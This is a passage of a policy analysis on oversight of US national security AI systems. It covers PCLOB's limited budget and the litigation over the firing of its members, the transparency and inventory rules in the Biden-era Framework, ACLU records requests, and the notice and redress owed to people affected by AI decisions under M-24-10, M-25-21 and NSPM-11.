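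Money was a larger problem. PCLOB had a budget of $12.3 million in 2023 to oversee all U.S. counterterrorism work, on which the government had spent an estimated $175 billion in 2018. The inspector general's office at DHS alone had $214.9 million, about seventeen times as much, though it covers a broader range of issues. Since its creation in 2007, PCLOB had issued eight public reports on counterterrorism programs and four follow-up assessments. A full report about every two years is far too slow for AI systems that agencies buy and update continually. The article gives no budget or staff number for the new authority, so it is hard to say how many systems that body could have reviewed.

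The plan also kept one of the ways PCLOB depends on the executive branch. PCLOB must go through the attorney general to subpoena records from a private company. Patel and Toomey rightly said that subpoena power would matter more for AI, since vendors often hold the training data, but they did not propose letting the authority issue its own subpoenas.

### PCLOB after January 2025

They also did not discuss when a president could fire the members. In January 2025 Trump fired PCLOB's three Democrats, Sharon Bradford Franklin, Travis LeBlanc and the computer scientist Edward Felten. That left only Beth Williams, who had served in the Justice Department during Trump's first term. The board needs at least three members to conduct business, LeBlanc told Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers*. In February the ACLU and other groups wrote to Congress, asking it to restore the board's independence and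 "shield it from interference" (Brennan Center, 2025).

LeBlanc and Felten sued that month. The statute did not explicitly require a president to have a reason for firing members, so they argued from its history. In their *Complaint* (2025), they pointed out that members once served at the president's "pleasure", but Congress later deleted that wording, moved the board out of the Executive Office of the President and made it an independent agency. Judge Reggie Walton agreed and declared their firings void in May, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025).

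But in July 2025 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended Walton's order during the appeal. The judges thought the government would probably win because the statute did not clearly limit the president's power, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. In October the court put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court had decided a similar case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

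That decision, Trump v. Slaughter, came on 29 June 2026 and weakened LeBlanc and Felten's position. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that Congress could not protect FTC commissioners from being fired without cause. It overruled Humphrey's Executor, the 1935 precedent behind such protections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). LeBlanc and Felten could still argue that PCLOB is different because it investigates and advises but does not regulate anyone. Chief Justice John Roberts acknowledged that some offices created by Congress may carry no executive power. But his examples were courts and the Federal Reserve, as reported in Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

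The appeal still appeared to be undecided in early December 2026. On 13 November, James (2026) argued for the fired members on behalf of the Brennan Center in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*. Four days later, a D.C. Circuit panel considered Trump's removal of members from two "obscure government boards", according to *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026). Given the timing, PCLOB was probably one of them.

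PCLOB's staff have kept publishing under rules that the full board adopted in October 2024 for periods without a quorum. In an April 2026 report, they called Section 702 one of the country's most valuable tools and found that recent reforms were helping privacy. In Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, dismissed the report as the work of a Trump appointee. That may be too harsh on the staff, who can still criticize an agency. In another report, listed on PCLOB's *Events and Press* page, they found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked "rigor and clarity". But the page lists no report on AI in 2026, although the board had been looking into the subject two years earlier.

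If Congress had adopted the April 2024 plan by expanding PCLOB, the new authority would probably have lost its quorum in the same week. A clause protecting members from dismissal would have answered the appeals court's objection to the statute, but after Slaughter the clause might itself be unconstitutional. Giving the authority more power, such as a veto over waivers, would make that problem worse, because blocking an agency's decision looks much more like executive power than advising on it does. Congress could instead put the reviewers in the legislative branch, like the Government Accountability Office, which already audits agencies. A president could not fire them, but agencies would probably resist giving them access to the most secret systems.

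## What would the public and the people affected be told?

An agency that checks its own AI may still be careful if outsiders can see the results. In the Just Security collection, Toomey found only "a handful of transparency measures" in the new rules. Six months earlier, he and Patel had written *Bringing Transparency to National Security Uses of Artificial Intelligence* for Just Security. They accepted that parts of some systems should stay secret, but thought the Biden administration was keeping far too much from the public. They asked it to include four steps in the coming memorandum.

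| What Patel and Toomey asked for | What the Framework required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow, public definition of "national security system", with criteria and examples | A footnote citing the existing definition in the statute | Missed |
| Detailed inventories of all AI in these systems, and ways to release information from them | A yearly inventory of high-impact uses, sent to the national security adviser | Partly met |
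| Disclosure of key documents on unclassified systems, and mandatory declassification review of the same documents for classified ones | No such duty | Missed |
| A yearly public report from each agency, with statistics on how its AI affects people in the United States | Waiver totals, lists of categories that departments added, and oversight officials' reports as far as secrecy allowed | Partly met |

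### The definition and the inventories

The definition of a national security system determined which rules applied. Patel and Toomey thought it was broad enough to cover anything from military targeting to immigration enforcement, and they wanted examples of systems that did not qualify, especially at the FBI and DHS. Without clear limits, an agency could remove a system from OMB's public inventory by labeling it a national security system.

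They also wanted each agency to write down its reasons for the label. OMB would review those reasons for unclassified systems, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for classified intelligence systems, and the Pentagon for classified military ones. One weakness in the proposal is that the Pentagon would have reviewed many of its own labels. The Framework required neither the written reasons nor the review.

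The White House required agencies to compile a useful inventory describing each high-impact use of AI, its purpose and benefits, its risks and how the agency was managing them. Patel and Toomey had asked for more, including a summary of each system's training data and every purpose for which any agency actually used it. The list of purposes would have shown whether officials were also using a counterterrorism tool to find people to deport. Patel and Toomey wanted the public to see some of this information, but the White House required agencies to send the inventory only to the national security adviser.

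### What the agencies had to publish

Each year, departments had to publish their total number of waivers and how many were still active. Without the inventory, readers could not compare those figures with a department's number of high-impact systems, and they would not learn which safeguards it had skipped. Privacy officers had to explain each waiver in their annual reports, but Patel was waiting to see how much those reports would reveal. She wrote in October 2024 that such reports had often been "sanitized", and that agencies might withhold even more by reading the protection for intelligence sources and methods too broadly.

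Departments that added prohibited or high-impact categories to the White House's list also had to publish those additions, with classified annexes where necessary.

The yearly reports by oversight officials could have told the public more. Officials had to describe their work on AI, keep as much of each report unclassified as practicable, and release whatever they could without exposing "classified or controlled information". The word "controlled" widens the exception considerably, since the government uses it for sensitive but unclassified material. The White House also did not require the reports to include error rates or the number of people affected, both of which Patel and Toomey had requested.

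An earlier OMB memorandum, M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), exempted the Pentagon from listing its AI uses individually. But the Pentagon still had to publish yearly totals for uses covered by OMB's rules, including how many affected rights or safety and whether they complied with the required safeguards. The White House could have asked for the same totals for national security systems with little risk to secrecy.

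Patel and Toomey also wanted to fix the privacy assessments that agencies already publish about systems handling personal data. Some appear years after a system goes into use. The FBI uses AI in its Threat Intake Processing System to score tips from phone calls, electronic leads and social media posts, but its published assessment of the system did not mention AI. The Framework did not address these assessments.

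### The surveillance court and the case for secrecy

Patel and Toomey argued that agencies could release more, and pointed to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews national security surveillance in secret. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence must review the court's significant opinions and declassify as much as practicable. The released opinions typically describe a surveillance program, report any rule violations and explain whether the program is lawful. Officials black out some operational details, though they have often been able to release such details.

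Some of these opinions have embarrassed the government. According to the ACLU's *Government Releases New Court Opinions Highlighting Further Abuse of Warrantless FISA Surveillance*, the court found that FBI field offices had repeatedly run prohibited searches of data collected under Section 702. They had searched the data while investigating ordinary crimes with no foreign connection, investigating the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and vetting Afghan refugees. The public would probably not have learned this from the FBI's summary of its work.

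But someone may have to sue to enforce the duty to release opinions. In February 2023 the ACLU sued for opinions that the government had not released, including one on Section 702. The parties agreed to end the case in April 2024.

The comparison also has a weakness that Patel and Toomey did not discuss. A judge writes the court's opinions after requiring the government to explain itself, whereas an agency would write the impact assessment of its own AI system, perhaps more cautiously if it expected to publish it. Declassification review would therefore work better alongside the independent oversight body that Patel and Toomey proposed the same month, because that body's staff could check the assessment against the system.

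The case for keeping some details secret is strong. A smuggler who knew which travel patterns raised a screening score could avoid them, and a foreign spy who knew which dialects the NSA's software handled badly could switch to one. This counts against part of Patel and Toomey's proposal. They wanted the annual reports to cover data inputs and the thresholds at which systems act, but publishing a threshold could help people stay below it.

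It is much harder to justify keeping secret how many people a system flagged, or how many of them it flagged by mistake. The director of national intelligence already publishes yearly figures on surveillance orders and on the people affected by some FBI, NSA and CIA surveillance. DHS and the FBI had also published basic descriptions of some systems that use facial recognition and the risks of those systems.

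Agencies sometimes fail to justify withholding records on AI. In September 2024 a federal judge found that the Pentagon had not adequately explained why it was withholding 5,000 pages on its use of AI from a journalist. The Pentagon had relied on an exemption for critical infrastructure, according to Mealey's *DOD Must Explain FOIA Exemption In AI Usage Case, Judge Says* (2024). The judge did not order the pages released, and the Pentagon could try again to justify withholding them.

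### The ACLU's attempts to get records

The ACLU had been trying to get such records for years under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request documents from federal agencies. It filed one request, *ACLU FOIA Request on Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (ACLU, 2021), on 26 March 2021. In an article that year about a congressionally mandated commission's report on AI, Toomey wrote that the public knew "next to nothing" about the specific systems agencies were using to make decisions about surveillance and watchlists.

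The second attempt was narrower. On 7 March 2024 the ACLU asked the NSA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Pentagon's inspector general for three groups of records on the NSA's use of AI:

- the inspectors general's joint evaluation of October 2022, and any responses to it;
- plans, studies, inventories and reports since January 2023, including a "roadmap" that Congress had required and a 60-day study of generative AI;
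- assessments since January 2022 of the risks to privacy, civil liberties and civil rights.

NSA officials had talked publicly about several of these documents. In his Senate statement, Toomey had asked the government to declassify one of them, the joint evaluation. According to the ACLU's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2024), the inspectors general had found "basic gaps" in how the NSA tracked its AI. The Framework's inventory might have helped the government close those gaps, but the public would not have seen the result.

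The NSA and the director's office refused to speed up the request. The inspector general's office put it in the expedited queue but warned that it might miss the deadline. None of them had released anything by 25 April, when the ACLU sued in federal court in New York. Toomey was among its lawyers. According to FedScoop's *ACLU seeks AI records from NSA, Defense Department in new lawsuit*, the suit came a month after OMB expanded its transparency requirements for civilian agencies.

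The ACLU's case page, last updated on 13 May 2024, lists the suit as ongoing (ACLU, 2024). The ACLU does not appear to have announced a ruling or a release of documents since. Someone could also have used FOIA to request an agency's Framework inventory, but the NSA case suggests this would be a slow way to learn about AI systems that change every few months.

### Notice, redress and the courts

A traveler can learn from a public report that an agency uses AI to screen people, but not whether it used AI to screen her. For other federal AI, OMB's M-24-10 had required agencies to notify people when AI that affected their rights led to an adverse decision about them, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government's Use of AI*. People could contest the decision and get a timely human review and, if appropriate, a remedy. Agencies also had to let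 people opt out and have a human decide from the start.

Someone denied a government benefit with the use of AI could find out and ask an official to reconsider. Toomey wanted an equivalent for national security AI. He accepted that the content and timing of notice might have to differ there, but argued that notice was still needed.

People who are never told that AI was used on them have trouble challenging it in court. A federal court will generally hear a case only if the plaintiff can show that the conduct she complains about injured her. A traveler who suspects that AI flagged her, but has no document or official statement to confirm it, may not be able to show that the system affected her. In their April 2024 article, Patel and Toomey wrote that people under national security surveillance often do not know about it, and that this severely limits their chances of redress.

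Notice would have helped her bring a claim under the Constitution or a statute, because she would have known what to challenge. It would not have let her sue under the Framework itself.

### A traveler and an employee

Suppose a screening model flags a woman at an airport as a possible security threat. Officers question her for four hours, search her phone and let her go. Under the Framework, the agency should have tested the model, trained the officers and kept a human responsible for the decision. If it did these things badly, she would have no way of knowing. The agency did not have to tell her that AI had flagged her, give her a reason or review the result.

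Suppose the Pentagon had refused a civilian analyst access to classified information, partly because an AI tool had marked his finances as suspicious. Special White House safeguards required his agency to notify him that it had used AI to inform an adverse employment decision, and they listed "access to classified information" as an example. If he disputed the decision, the agency had to offer timely human consideration and a possible remedy.

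These safeguards covered service members, civilian federal workers and people with a job offer from an agency. The Framework did not mention contractors, who also work with classified information. But it set a lower threshold for employees than for the public. AI counted as affecting federal personnel if its output was a "significant basis" for a decision, but it counted as high-impact only if its output was a "principal basis".

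The agency had to notify the employee only as far as law, regulation "and policy" allowed, so it might have been able to write a policy against telling him. It had to offer an appeal only "where practicable". Chief AI Officers could probably waive both safeguards, since the White House put the safeguards in the same part of the Framework as the minimum practices.

Toomey's statement that the memorandum was "silent" on notice and redress is therefore too broad if he meant to include the Framework. He was also wrong to suggest that the administration saw no need for any such baseline protection in national security AI. But his criticism holds for the traveler, and for the visa applicants and people on watchlists he had written about before the memorandum.

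The Framework's language on complaints only slightly weakens that criticism. The Framework listed tasks that "should be considered" for oversight officials, including making sure that the agency could "receive, investigate, respond to, and redress complaints" about its use of AI, even anonymous ones. The White House did not limit these to complaints from employees, so the traveler might have been able to complain. But she would first have had to suspect that AI was involved, and an agency could consider the task and decide not to assign it to anyone.

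The employee's safeguards also make it harder to defend giving the traveler none. Decisions about access to secrets are among the most sensitive a security agency makes, yet the White House thought the agency could usually tell the person that AI had played a part. The government does have reasons to treat the traveler differently. It knows much less about her than about its own employee, and telling a real suspect that a model had flagged her could help her avoid being flagged again.

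That objection is strongest when the government is watching someone secretly, because notice would reveal the surveillance itself. It is weaker after an open search or a visa refusal, when the person already knows that officials acted against her. An agency could then tell her that AI contributed to the decision and have an official review the case, without revealing which data raised her score. It could delay the notice during an active investigation.

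### M-25-21 and the replacement rules

By 2025 the protections Toomey had held up as a model were at risk. In March a coalition led by the ACLU (2025) urged OMB to keep both kinds of notice in M-24-10: the plain-language public inventories and the notices to "negatively affected individuals". On 3 April OMB's new director, Russell Vought (2025), replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*.

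He kept the public inventories and their exceptions for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The ACLU was pleased that testing, impact assessments, human oversight and appeals remained, but said OMB had removed express notice of adverse actions. People affected by AI should still have access to a human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", but without notice some will not know that there is anything to appeal.

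M-25-21 does not cover national security systems either, but in June 2026 the White House named it in NSPM-11 as a model for the new policy on those systems, "to the extent appropriate". If officials followed the model closely, the traveler could get more protection than the Framework gave her. Vought's memo presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking to enter the country, or of individuals in law enforcement contexts. People in both groups could then appeal. Agencies must also publish a summary of each waiver and its justification, whereas the Framework required only totals.

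However, M-25-21 exempts the intelligence agencies from these requirements, so a policy copied from it might leave out the NSA and the CIA. The Pentagon analyst could probably still appeal, but his agency would no longer have to tell him that AI had counted against him.
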